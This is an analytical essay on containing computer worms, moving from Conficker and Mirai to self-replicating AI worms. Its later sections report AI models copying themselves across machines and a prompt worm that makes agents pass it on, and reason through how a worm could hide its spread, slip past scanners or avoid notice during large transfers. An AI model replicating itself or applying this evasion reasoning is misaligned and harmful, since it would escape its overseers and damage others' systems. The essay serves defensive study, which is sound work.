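On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw in Windows that criminals were already exploiting. Conficker A, the first version of the worm, appeared on 21 November and entered through that flaw. The patch kept it out, but the security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. At a monitoring station run by the research institute SRI International, the number of infected computers trying to get in rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour within 15 hours. By late December SRI put the total number of infected computers at 1 to 1.5 million.

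Conficker's author needed a way to send orders to the infected machines. Earlier networks of hijacked computers had looked for orders at a few dozen fixed domains (website names), and defenders had learned to block those domains. Each copy of Conficker A instead calculated a new list of 250 domains every day and tried them all. The author could calculate the same list and had to register only one name on it. Researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they knew every future list. But owning one of the domains didn't let them command the worm, because the author had used encryption to keep anyone else from issuing orders.

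Conficker B followed on 29 December. Version A had relied on a file of geographic data from an outside website. Researchers had shut off access to the file, so the author built it into version B. This version also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks, so the patch alone no longer protected a machine. It disabled popular antivirus programs and avoided domains that belonged to researchers.

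In late 2008 the security company FireEye had already tried registering the domain names that the Srizbi spam network would look for. This kept the network's authors out for about two weeks, but FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and the authors regained control. In early February 2009, Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run endings such as .com and .info agreed to register or block every name on Conficker's list. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees, which it said nobody had asked it to do before. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the names ending in .cn. When the coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February, it had secured every domain the worm would look for over the next 10 days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

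The worm's author responded four days later with a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Conficker C, a major rewrite, appeared within about three weeks. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domains a day instead of 250, and each infected machine would try 500 of them. The domains used more than 100 different endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Machines with version C could also pass updates directly to one another, and the worm blocked their owners from visiting the websites of Microsoft and the antivirus companies.

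The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of more than 100 countries to cooperate. Some registries wanted court orders, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Many of the volunteers had other jobs and did this work at night and on weekends. By late March at least 300 people were on the main mailing list, and some members worried that the worm's author was one of them. During this time, the group overlooked a few domains on the older list (the Rendon Group counts two in one place and three in another). Nearly a million machines moved from the earlier versions to version C.

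On 1 April the group blocked all of version C's domains, and nothing happened, despite great excitement in the press. A week later the author used the direct links between machines to send out version E, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software from another criminal group. Version E was set to remove itself on 3 May, which made researchers think the author had rented the machines out. The Rendon Group knew of no later move by the author.

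### What the author overcame and what held

The group had to block the domains with almost no misses. A list of 250 names a day comes to about 91,000 a year, and the group could miss no more than one name in 130,000, on average, to have an even chance of blocking every name for a year. At 50,000 names a day, it could miss no more than one in 26 million.

But the longer list also made each missed name less useful to the author. Since each machine tried only one name in 100, a single missed domain would have reached about 1 percent of the machines that day, and reaching half of them would have taken about 70 domains. The few machines that received an update could then have passed it to the others, though. Some members suspected that the list was a decoy, meant to exhaust them while updates spread through the direct links. The small reach of each domain is consistent with that suspicion, as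 is version E, which needed no domain.

The worm's author got around the patch by adding other ways to spread, around the removal tools by disabling them, and around the blocked domains by connecting the infected machines to each other. But blocking the original 250 domain names a day still worked. The group let none through after March, so millions of machines with early versions of the worm could no longer receive commands. Nearly everyone interviewed considered this the group's main success.

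Cutting copies of Conficker off from their author did not stop them from spreading. In May 2009 they were infecting an estimated 50,000 machines a day, including some they had infected before. A year after the first version appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had version A or B. At one point more than 12,000 networks had infected machines on any given day, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material. Version C, which the author could still reach, shrank from over a million internet addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The Rendon Group's table of versions lists no way for C to enter a new machine, which would explain the decline. The undirected versions lasted better than the one a person could still direct, because they were still spreading and many machines were unpatched.

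Members called the effort to clean infected machines an "absolute failure" and said it was "barely even touched". The group knew where many of the machines were because they kept contacting domains the group controlled. But it had no organized way to reach the internet providers who could have told the owners. Many machines also ran counterfeit copies of Windows, whose users were much less likely to install patches.

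It is unclear how well the blocking would have worked against someone more determined. The worm's author controlled one of the largest networks of hijacked computers but is known to have used it only for a few weeks of spam and fake antivirus software. The publicity may have frightened the author, or the author may have been waiting for a better offer. The Rendon Group remarks that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", and interviewees thought a determined author would have found a gap in the blocking.

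### Mirai and its heirs

Unlike Conficker's author, who kept control of the code, Mirai's creators gave theirs away. Mirai infected routers, cameras and video recorders through factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the worm for seven months, mainly by recording the probes that reached 4.7 million unused internet addresses. The worm started from a single address on 1 August 2016, infected about 11,000 devices in its first 10 minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours, and then settled at 200,000 to 300,000. Its operators used these devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed.

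On 30 September someone published Mirai's source code on a hackers' forum. Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that several operators were running their own versions. The versions competed for the same devices, and each removed its rivals from any device it took over. By mid-October two newer versions had overtaken the original. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic to websites. Engadget reports that the attack knocked Amazon, PayPal and Twitter offline for many users, and that Sony, whose PlayStation Network was the intended target, estimated its lost revenue at $2.7 million.

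At the end of November, a variant that spread in a new way, through the system providers use to manage home routers, briefly raised the total to 600,000. The newly infected routers were mostly in Europe, and many had dropped out of the count by 10 December. Antonakakis and colleagues think the best explanation is that Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the attack. The total fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

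Antonakakis and colleagues also looked at where Mirai infections had fallen most since September. Telefónica Colombia had lost 98.5 percent of its infected devices, the Vietnamese provider VNPT 90 percent and Claro 80 percent. Those three networks accounted for 30 percent of the total decrease. The researchers infer that some providers had acted against the worm, although they did not observe what the providers did. A fall so concentrated in a few networks is hard to explain by owners acting one at a time. An owner could remove Mirai by restarting the device, but the password stayed the same, so the worm could come back. Quarantining infected customers cleared most Mirai infections within two weeks, but that also depended on providers.

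Arrests came too late to explain much of the decline. Mirai's main author was publicly identified on 18 January 2017, and police arrested the suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack on 23 February, five days before the measurements ended. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, reports that Mirai's three creators, Jha, White and Norman, pleaded guilty and agreed to help the FBI in return for lighter sentences.

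By then other people had the code. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analyzed more than 32,000 samples and describes malware developers who kept adding ways to break into devices and methods of attack. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) examined new descendants nine years after the first outbreak. Censys cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare ranking Mirai traffic as the third most common kind of network-flooding attack in early 2025.

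### Worms released against worms

When owners don't clean their machines, someone may be tempted to do it for them. The anti-worm CRClean was never deployed, but Welchia was. It appeared in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm, and entered Windows computers through the same flaw. It then deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had also programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

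Welchia patched machines, but it searched for them so aggressively that its traffic overwhelmed networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Network administrators had to remove it like any other worm. Many organizations had also delayed the patch to test it first, and Welchia installed it without their approval.

The author of Hajime, a worm that researchers discovered in October 2016, was more careful. Hajime spread to the same kinds of devices as Mirai and blocked several of the network ports that Mirai and its variants used to get in. The author left a message on infected devices claiming to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". The security company Kaspersky estimated in 2017 that Hajime was on about 300,000 devices, and researchers found no attack code in it. But its copies took updates from one another, so the author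 could have added attack code at any time, and device owners had only the message to assure them that this wouldn't happen.

Hajime's protection also disappeared when a device restarted. The device then went to whichever worm found it first. If Hajime's copies probed a device h times an hour and Mirai's m times, Hajime would win a share of

h / (h + m)

of the restarts. With three times as many probes as Mirai, it would get three-quarters of the devices and Mirai the rest. This resembles biological control, in which the released organism has to keep its numbers up for as long as the pest is around. Had Hajime's author withdrawn it, the devices would have been as vulnerable as before. Welchia's patches, by contrast, stayed in place after the worm was gone.

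In October 2026 Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, suggested that AI worms could serve benevolent purposes, according to a paraphrase in a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva. He said recent events had settled whether AI worms were plausible, and the better question was "how we will employ them, counter them", or combine them with other technologies. He did not say what the purposes would be, but cleaning up after hostile worms is the obvious one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed something similar that August in *Import AI 467* (Clark 2026). He expects an internet full of attacking and defending AI agents, and thinks people may have to release their own to act as "white blood cells".

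The argument for using a worm to repair machines is that nothing else reaches the ones nobody maintains, as the Conficker group found. An AI worm could also avoid some of Welchia's mistakes by searching for machines slowly, checking what a machine was for before restarting it, and testing whether a fix had worked.

A worm built to fight hostile worms would still break into other people's computers, which is a crime in most countries whatever the intention. It could misclassify a machine whose purpose isn't visible from inside, such as one controlling hospital equipment. A harder problem is that it would have to resist removal to compete with hostile worms, so its makers might also struggle to recall it. Someone else might also take control of it. Members of the Conficker group worried that another organization or a government could hijack Conficker despite its encryption.

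Others doubt that the danger justifies any of this. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called Anthropic's television experiment "nifty stunt hacking" and said nothing about it was truly feasible or impactful. Jonas Guan, who helped build the Toronto prototype, said that worms are predictable and detectable, and that defenders can block them at several layers. A provider or manufacturer that can update devices itself, as Deutsche Telekom did, can do what a benevolent worm would do, with far less risk. The case for the worm is strongest for devices that no company still supports, but many of those have no patch for it to install.

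### An AI in the author's place

Conficker's author released five versions in less than five months and took four days to respond to the coalition's announcement. Most of the changes reacted to what defenders had already done, although the author showed some foresight by using encryption in version A. Each version was identical on every machine that received it.

An AI worm would share few of these limits on attention. The prototype that Guan and colleagues built makes a new plan for each machine, and if one copy fails, another can try again. Clark reports that the prototype succeeds about 80 percent of the time at finding a flaw, 53 percent at exploiting it and 88 percent at copying itself, or about 37 percent overall. At that rate, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 75 percent of the time, but the real figure is probably lower because copies of the same model are likely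 to fail for the same reasons. Copies can learn from earlier attempts, however. Scripps News reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, success rates rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones when copies inherited notes from their predecessors.

It is less certain that an AI would be faster. On a powerful machine, it could revise a plan in seconds. But Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic ran a model across 15 cheap television boxes, together they produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that rate, a plan of 400 tokens, about 300 words, would take 17 minutes. That is still faster than the four days Conficker's author took, unless the AI needs several hundred such plans to produce what the author wrote in that time.

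The need for money limits people who direct worms, and it might partly limit an AI too. Renting out Conficker attracted attention and gave researchers a clue to the author's motives. An AI that steals computing power needs no salary, but it may want to buy things it can't steal. TechRadar describes Anthropic's suggestion that a worm could cover its costs by selling its services on a freelancing site. Investigators could then trace its customers and payments.

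The police can't arrest an AI, though they could arrest whoever released it. This difference matters less than it might seem, because Conficker's author had still not been arrested when the Rendon Group reported, and Mirai's descendants kept running after the arrests since its code was already public. Fear of arrest may matter more, if it is why Conficker's author did so little with so many machines. In that case, an AI that didn't care about being caught wouldn't be held back by that fear, and past worms would be a poor guide to how much damage it would do.

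The greatest difference between a worm directed by people and one directed by AI is how the planner reaches the copies. The Conficker group succeeded by blocking communication between the worm's author and the infected machines. There is no such link to block if each copy carries its own planner or can run one on a machine it has hijacked. The Toronto prototype runs its planner on hijacked machines that have powerful graphics processors. Blocking communication would still stop its copies from sharing what they learn. Copies that communicate need a way to tell each other's messages from defenders' forgeries, as Conficker's author did.

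Anthropic's replication test was closer to Conficker. GLM-5.2, the only model that reliably completed the process, was far too large for the simulated devices, so it directed the spread from a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 was therefore not copying itself. Disconnecting that server would have stopped the spread, because the smaller model could not continue it.

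## Whether an AI that hides can be found in time

Quarantine and signature detection work only if someone finds the infected machines before they infect many others. Epidemiologists can measure how hard that is. In 2003, health workers stopped severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) without a vaccine by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked which other diseases these measures could stop. They found that this depended about as much on when people become infectious as on how many others they infect.

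### Spread before symptoms

Let θ (theta) be the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, whether they develop symptoms later or never. If health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, only this share of the transmission remains. R falls from R0 to R0 × θ, and the outbreak shrinks if

R0 × θ < 1

So each infected person must infect fewer than one other person, on average, before falling ill. If isolation prevents only a fraction ε of the transmission that follows symptoms, then

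R = R0 × (1 − ε + ε × θ)

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four diseases. The last column multiplies their upper estimates.

| Disease | R0 | θ | R under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | under 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | up to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30 to 50% | up to 10.5 |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | up to about 5 |

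SARS patients carried the most virus 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. If each patient would otherwise have infected four others on average (R0 = 4), and 11 percent of transmission happened before or without symptoms (θ), isolation that was 90 percent effective would have cut R to about 0.8. At 75 percent effectiveness, R would have been about 1.3, and the outbreak would have kept growing without other measures.

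HIV has an R0 in roughly the same range as SARS, but people with HIV can transmit it for years before they have symptoms of AIDS. With an R0 of 3, perfectly isolating everyone once they had symptoms would still leave R at 2.4 or more. Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolation and contact tracing would have done little to control the early HIV pandemic.

θ also depends on the defenders, because infections that happen while a sick person waits for isolation count toward it. In Hong Kong, patients with SARS often went two days or more between falling ill and entering hospital. Any such delay raises θ.

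Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, still consider R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb. They name transmission without symptoms as a key reason SARS-CoV-2 is still circulating and SARS is not. They also point out that widespread testing can find infected people who feel well, so a high θ is less of an obstacle when defenders can test instead of waiting for symptoms.

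The hidden share of spread can rise even when a defense is working. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* explains that better isolation of visibly sick people raises the share of infections that come from everyone else, while lowering R, the average number of people each case infects. If each case infects one person before symptoms and four afterwards, the hidden share is 20 percent. If isolation then prevents three of the later infections, the hidden share rises to 50 percent, but R drops from 5 to 2.

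### Concealment as a rise in θ

For an infected computer, a symptom is anything that leads defenders to it, and θ is the share of its spreading that happens before they disconnect it. θ can be high even if a worm doesn't try to hide. Slammer, for example, finished spreading before anyone could respond.

An AI that plans could deliberately raise θ, the share of spreading that happens before a copy gives itself away. Suppose an AI worm has an R0 of 5 and a θ of 0.1. Perfect isolation would hold R at 0.5. If the copies hid well enough to raise θ to 0.3, R would be 1.5 and the same defense would fail, although R0 hadn't changed.

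In practice R0 would probably fall, because a copy that hides spreads more slowly. Hiding raises R0 × θ, the number of machines a copy infects before anyone finds it, only if it delays discovery by more than it slows the spread.

Measuring θ is also harder for an AI worm than for a disease. Fraser and colleagues suggest estimating it by tracing the first few hundred cases. If a worm hides, defenders can trace only the copies they find, so the estimate would be based on the ones that were hidden least well. The estimate could also go out of date quickly if the copies changed their behavior.

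### What signatures can detect

In the 1980s the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every computer virus without error. His argument is short. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, which examines any program and correctly reports whether it is a virus, meaning a program that spreads. Someone else can then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector reports:

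- If the detector reports a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus and the detector is wrong.
- If the detector reports no virus, the program spreads, so it is a virus and the detector is wrong again.

A perfect detector cannot exist, however much computing power the defender has. This was true long before AI could write programs.

The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that recognizes every virus now in circulation, or one that never misses a virus but sometimes raises a false alarm. Defenders can also avoid having to judge unknown programs by allowing only approved ones to run. But this gives weaker protection against an AI that works through approved programs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Palisade replication experiment, in which the copies consisted of a publicly available model, ordinary software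 for running it, and a set of instructions. Many companies have good reasons to approve both the model and the software.

Signatures have a more practical weakness. By 1990 some virus writers had made viruses that changed their own code with each copy, so a stretch of code taken from one copy might not appear in the next. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious programs inside a simulated computer and examining what they turned into. This often worked because these viruses changed by fixed rules, which defenders could study once they had captured a copy. A language model can rewrite a program in far more ways, and a captured copy would not contain a list of rules that covers them all.

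Behavioral detection avoids this problem by looking at what a program does. A worm can change its code completely, but it still has to find other machines, get into them and start copies there. But system administrators also connect to many machines and install software on them, so harmless activity often sets off the alarms.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, one of them infected, and an alarm that goes off each day for 99 percent of infected machines and 0.1 percent of healthy ones. On a typical day, it will produce about ten false alarms and one real one. Staff could probably investigate all eleven. If the alarm went off for 1 percent of healthy machines, there would be about a hundred false alarms a day, and staff might start to ignore them. A worm designed to look ordinary forces defenders to choose between missing it and accepting more false alarms. But once it has infected 50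 machines, they may all set off the same alarm, which staff would find much harder to dismiss.

### A worm that gets reworded

An experiment with a prompt worm shows that changing form can have a drawback. A prompt worm is a text that makes AI agents pass it on to other agents, and it does no planning. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested one in an isolated network on copies of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running AI agents. In some trials, the agents spread the worm by sharing a link or recommending an add-on, so its text stayed the same. In others, each agent wrote the text out again for the next, and the wording drifted.

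Zhang and colleagues point out that exact matching won't reliably catch a text that keeps changing, but they did not test the reworded copies against a scanner. They measured how much rewording weakened the worm by starting 30 chains of infection for each method and following them for up to five steps.

| How the worm spread | Success rate per step | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an add-on | 96% | 4.8 |
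| Sharing a link | 86% | 4.1 |
| Writing the text out again | 74% | 3.0 |

The reworded instructions gradually became vaguer and less commanding. An order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a colleague, which the next agent was more likely to ignore. This happened even though the worm's text included an instruction to check copies word by word.

The loss was too small to stop an outbreak. If each agent contacts five others per round, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the success rates give an R of 4.8 for the add-on and 3.7 for the reworded text. Over longer chains, the gap might widen if the text kept getting worse, or narrow because the copies whose wording survived best would infect the most agents. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report that automated optimization can produce texts that keep working after agents summarize and paraphrase them, so the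 trade-off may not be permanent.

A prompt worm degrades because the agents that rewrite it don't try to preserve its effect. This may not happen with an AI that plans. If it understood what its instructions were for, it could reword them and check that the new version still worked.

Zhang and colleagues also found direct evidence that rewriting a worm defeats scanners that look for known patterns. Hermes, a second agent program, scans new add-ons using more than 65 rules. It blocked the original worm in every attempt but let through versions the researchers adapted, without any warning. These versions completed the infection cycle in 57 percent of trials, while the add-on completed it in 91 percent on OpenClaw. People did this rewriting beforehand, as Conficker's author did.

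Some defenses made infections harder to notice without doing much to stop them. When the researchers blocked the commands the worm was meant to run, it did no visible damage, but 70 percent of agents still passed it on, down from 76 percent. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", much like chickens vaccinated against Marek's disease, which can spread the virus without getting sick.

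In their projections, the worm would also persist if owners found and cleaned half of all infected agents in every round. It would remain on 37 to 58 percent of agents, depending on the model the agents ran. To eliminate it, owners would have to clean about two-thirds of infected agents per round for the most resistant model and about four-fifths for the least resistant.

Keeping the agents' tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where changes don't last, stopped the worm in every trial without anyone having to detect it. But none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had sandboxing turned on.

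### The price of hiding

A worm that spreads slowly to avoid attention makes far fewer copies in the same time. With unlimited hosts, one copy becomes about a billion in 30 days if the number of copies doubles every day, but only about 20 if it doubles every week.

Growth also makes discovery more likely. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that n copies all escape notice is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 82 percent for 20 copies, 50 percent for 69, and less than 1 percent for 500. The worm that doubles daily reaches 500 copies in nine days, and the one that doubles weekly takes nine weeks. Spreading slowly therefore delays discovery but doesn't let the worm grow larger first, unless it also makes each copy harder to find.

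If the risk of discovery builds up over time, a worm that spreads slowly has to hide better. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being discovered per day, a worm that doubles daily will have about 49 copies by the time there is a 50 percent chance that someone has found one. A worm that doubles weekly will have only about 8, because its copies are exposed for about seven times as long. To reach 49 copies at the same odds, the slower worm would have to cut the daily risk per copy to about a seventh of a percent.

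These figures favor defenders, but they hold only if each copy's chance of discovery is independent of the others'. Copies of one AI model are likely to behave similarly, and many companies buy the same security products. If those products have a blind spot, they may miss every copy.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the available tools can't detect the worm, and a 10 percent chance that they detect each copy with a probability of 10 percent. The average chance of detecting a given copy is still 1 percent, but the chance that all 500 copies escape notice is about 90 percent instead of less than 1 percent. More copies help defenders only if at least some of the defenders look in different ways.

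Security companies have had such blind spots. In 2012, researchers identified Flame, a spying program that could copy itself to other machines. Mikko Hyppönen of the Finnish security company F-Secure then found that his company had received samples in 2010 and 2011, but its automated systems had not flagged them as suspicious. More samples of the same kind would probably not have changed the result.

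### What one discovered copy reveals

Similarity between copies helps defenders once they find one, because they can study it for shared features and search every machine for those features. In the blind spot example, the first discovery might remove the blind spot that hid all 500 copies. If a worm's copies varied, a single discovery would expose fewer of them, but some would probably be easier to find than others, so the first discovery might come sooner.

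Air and colleagues report that in the Palisade experiment, the copies transferred the model in several ways and set it up differently on different machines, although nobody had asked them to vary their methods. Defenders who searched for the exact files and settings of one copy might therefore miss the next. The model itself is a large and recognizable file, but thousands of people download the same models for legitimate purposes, so finding one on a server is only weak evidence that an AI copied itself there.

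A discovered copy also leads to others through its contacts. According to *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, this works for diseases because undetected cases are most likely to be among the contacts of known ones, so searching there takes less effort than searching everyone. Tracing and quarantine succeeded against smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease in Britain.

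Tracing can spread through a network of infected machines, so it has its own reproduction number, the average number of further machines that each discovery leads to. If every infected machine has infected R others, and defenders can follow each connection, in either direction, with probability q, that number is q × R. If R is 3 and records survive for 80 percent of connections, each discovery leads to 2.4 others on average, and the search can expand to much of the outbreak. If records survive for only 20 percent, the search soon stops, after finding about two machines besides the first.

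So good records matter most after the first discovery. Keeping them where an intruder can't alter them helps defenders even if they don't know how the worm hides. Tracing also has to be quick. Thompson and colleagues point out that when infections follow one another rapidly, contacts may have infected others by the time tracers reach them. A computer can search connection records much faster than a health worker can interview patients, but only if the machines' owners share those records.

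Copies that depend on each other are easier to trace. In the prototype built by Guan and colleagues, infected machines too weak to run the model had to send their questions to a stronger machine. Defenders who found one weak machine could follow that traffic to the stronger one, and from there to all the others it served. A copy that runs its own model doesn't need this traffic, but it must first get the model.

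### A hundred gigabytes per copy

The largest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly thinks a size like this would give an AI worm away. Futurism quotes him asking how much noise it would make to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time a machine was hacked. Experts made the same objection in the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

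A rough calculation supports him. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Moving 119 gigabytes within an hour would use more than a quarter of a typical office connection of one gigabit per second. If the transfer used only 1 percent of the connection, it would take about 26 hours. To avoid being conspicuous, the worm would have to take about a day longer over each copy.

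Smaller models weaken the objection. In the same experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33 percent of the attempts in which it did not refuse, compared with 19 percent for the larger model, which has 122 billion. If the smaller model used the same amount of storage per parameter as the larger one, it would take up about 26 gigabytes, and the slow transfer would take about six hours. Small models are also improving. One with 35 billion parameters never copied itself, but its successor of the same size did so in 13 percent of attempts. Even so, 26 gigabytes is a lot of data to move unnoticed through a network where people mostly send email and documents.

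Whether anyone notices a large AI worm depends on what is normal for the network. Companies that develop or run AI routinely move models of this size between machines, and their graphics processors are often busy. They also own many of the machines that could run a large model. The worm would therefore attract the least attention on the networks where it could most easily run. O'Reilly's argument applies best to ordinary offices, where few machines could run the worm.

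Internet providers looking for copies of an AI that spread directly from home to home would do better to watch what devices such as streaming boxes send than what they download. A model small enough for a streaming box might be several gigabytes, about the size of a high-definition film, so the download would not look strange by itself. But a streaming box rarely has a reason to send that much data to another home.

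Air and colleagues doubt that defenders would react in time even if there were signs to detect. They compare the 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. A copy that went unnoticed for 10 days could do nearly all of its spreading before being detected, which would put θ close to 1. In one of their tests, the 27-billion-parameter model spread to three more machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

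The comparison is probably too pessimistic. The figure of 10 days covers all kinds of intrusions, many of them by people who tried to avoid notice and didn't need to move a large model. A worm that filled a quarter of a company's connection every hour would be easier to notice than most of those intrusions. But a company might notice the traffic within minutes and still take days to work out what it was.

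Neither experiment can give a value for θ, because nobody in either one was trying to find the worm. The Palisade targets had no intrusion detection or other layers of defense. Guan and colleagues tested their prototype on a network without antivirus software, active firewalls or monitoring. They had not built it to hide, and they warn that a future worm might not leave the traces that theirs did. To measure θ, researchers would have to give defenders ordinary monitoring tools and count how many machines each copy infected before they disconnected it.

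## Whether holes can be closed faster than an AI finds them

Patching works even if nobody finds the infected machines, but each patch closes only one route. An AI that works out its own routes may have many to choose from, so patching can stop it only if defenders close those routes faster than it finds them.

### Many routes into one machine

Suppose that a worm can use ten routes, and that each is open on 5 percent of machines, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are closed on a given machine is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the worm can get into the other 40 percent. With n routes, the exposed share is

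1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Routes the worm can use | Share of machines exposed | Share exposed after owners close one route everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 77% |

Closing a route protects only the machines that had no other route open, and there are fewer of those when a worm can use more routes. If each infected machine tries ten others before someone disconnects it, R, the average number it infects, is ten times the share of machines that are exposed. If each route is open on 5% of machines, independently of the others, a worm with one route has an R of 0.5 and dies out, while a worm with ten has an R of about 4. Closing one of the ten lowers R only to about 3.7, and owners would have to close eight to bring it below 1.

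A virus facing a vaccine with several targets has to escape them all, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of escaping each one, which favors the defender. A worm has the advantage because it needs only one open route, so the defender has to close every route, and the chance of doing that is the product of the chances of closing each one.

A worm with ten built-in routes could enter the same machines without planning. But a language model may be able to add to its routes by reading public descriptions of flaws.

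The figures change if the openings are correlated. Owners who skip one update often skip others. In the extreme case, the same 5 percent of machines have all ten routes open. The worm can then enter only those machines, but closing one route protects none of them because the other nine are still open.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that 10 percent of machines are neglected, and that each route is open on 32 percent of the neglected machines and 2 percent of the rest. Each route is still open on an average of 5 percent of all machines, but the ten routes together now expose 26 percent of machines instead of 40 percent. Bringing the neglected machines up to the standard of the others would lower the exposed share to 18 percent. Closing four or five of the ten routes on every machine would lower it by about as much.

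Stolen passwords create another kind of correlation, because a password found on one machine may open several others. New openings therefore appear as the worm spreads, and patching doesn't close them. The copies of the Toronto prototype shared the passwords they found.

### The Toronto experiment

The best evidence on how many routes a language model can use is still the prototype worm that Guan and colleagues built. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, which included Linux and Windows machines and small connected devices. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in each computer, either a software flaw with a published description or a mistake that no patch fixes, such as a default password or careless setting. The worm used a freely available model from 2025 that ran on a single graphics processor, and nobody helped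 the worm after its release.

On average, it correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took over 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method but made an error in carrying it out. Other copies of the worm made up for this by retrying machines that had resisted the first. Averaged by machine rather than by attempt, the worm succeeded 52 percent of the time against published flaws and 55 percent against the other weaknesses. (The 53 percent that Jack Clark reported probably comes from this way of counting.) Installing every patch would therefore have fixed the published flaws but left the other weaknesses, which the worm exploited about as successfully.

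Guan and colleagues also added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, using public advisories it looked up as it ran. For two of the flaws, the document it retrieved already contained instructions for an attack. The result shows that a small model can use newly published information within weeks, but not that it can discover flaws itself. The researchers say on their project page that the prototype used no previously unknown flaws.

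The test conditions favored the worm. Every machine had a hole, whereas on a real network the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones. No defensive software was running. The model was also poor at copying itself, and it needed purpose-built tools from the researchers for packaging its code and starting it on another machine to reach the 88 percent success rate that Clark reported.

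In the main runs, the copies also used a shared pool of graphics processors that the researchers provided, so the measured speed may be too high. In a separate test of setting up the model on captured machines, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

In the experiment, the number of copies of the worm rose in a roughly straight line and then slowed, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. If every copy had spread as fast as the first, the number would have risen exponentially at the start, as in an epidemic. A network of 33 machines is too small to tell whether the worm would spread this way elsewhere, since the copies may have run short of easy targets almost at once.

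People who think patching won't stop an AI that plans can point out that the weaknesses differed from machine to machine, so fixing any one of them would have saved only a few machines. An owner who had installed every patch could still have lost machines through careless settings.

People who think spread depends mainly on conditions can reply that the researchers set the most important condition, the share of vulnerable machines, at 100 percent. If the share were 5 percent, and the worm spent as long on a secure machine as on a vulnerable one, the 16 or so successes that took five days in the experiment would take about 100 days. A better model might recognize secure machines sooner, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the planted holes.

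The experiment also somewhat supports the view that defenses have long faced adapting opponents. The prototype relied on known flaws and familiar kinds of mistake. Defenders could read the same advisories, so publishing a flaw helps whichever side acts first.

### The race after disclosure

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier. NotPetya exploited the same flaw in June and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both worms copied themselves without planning, and both succeeded because so many owners had not installed the patch.

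Attackers have become much faster since then. Google's researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before there was a patch.

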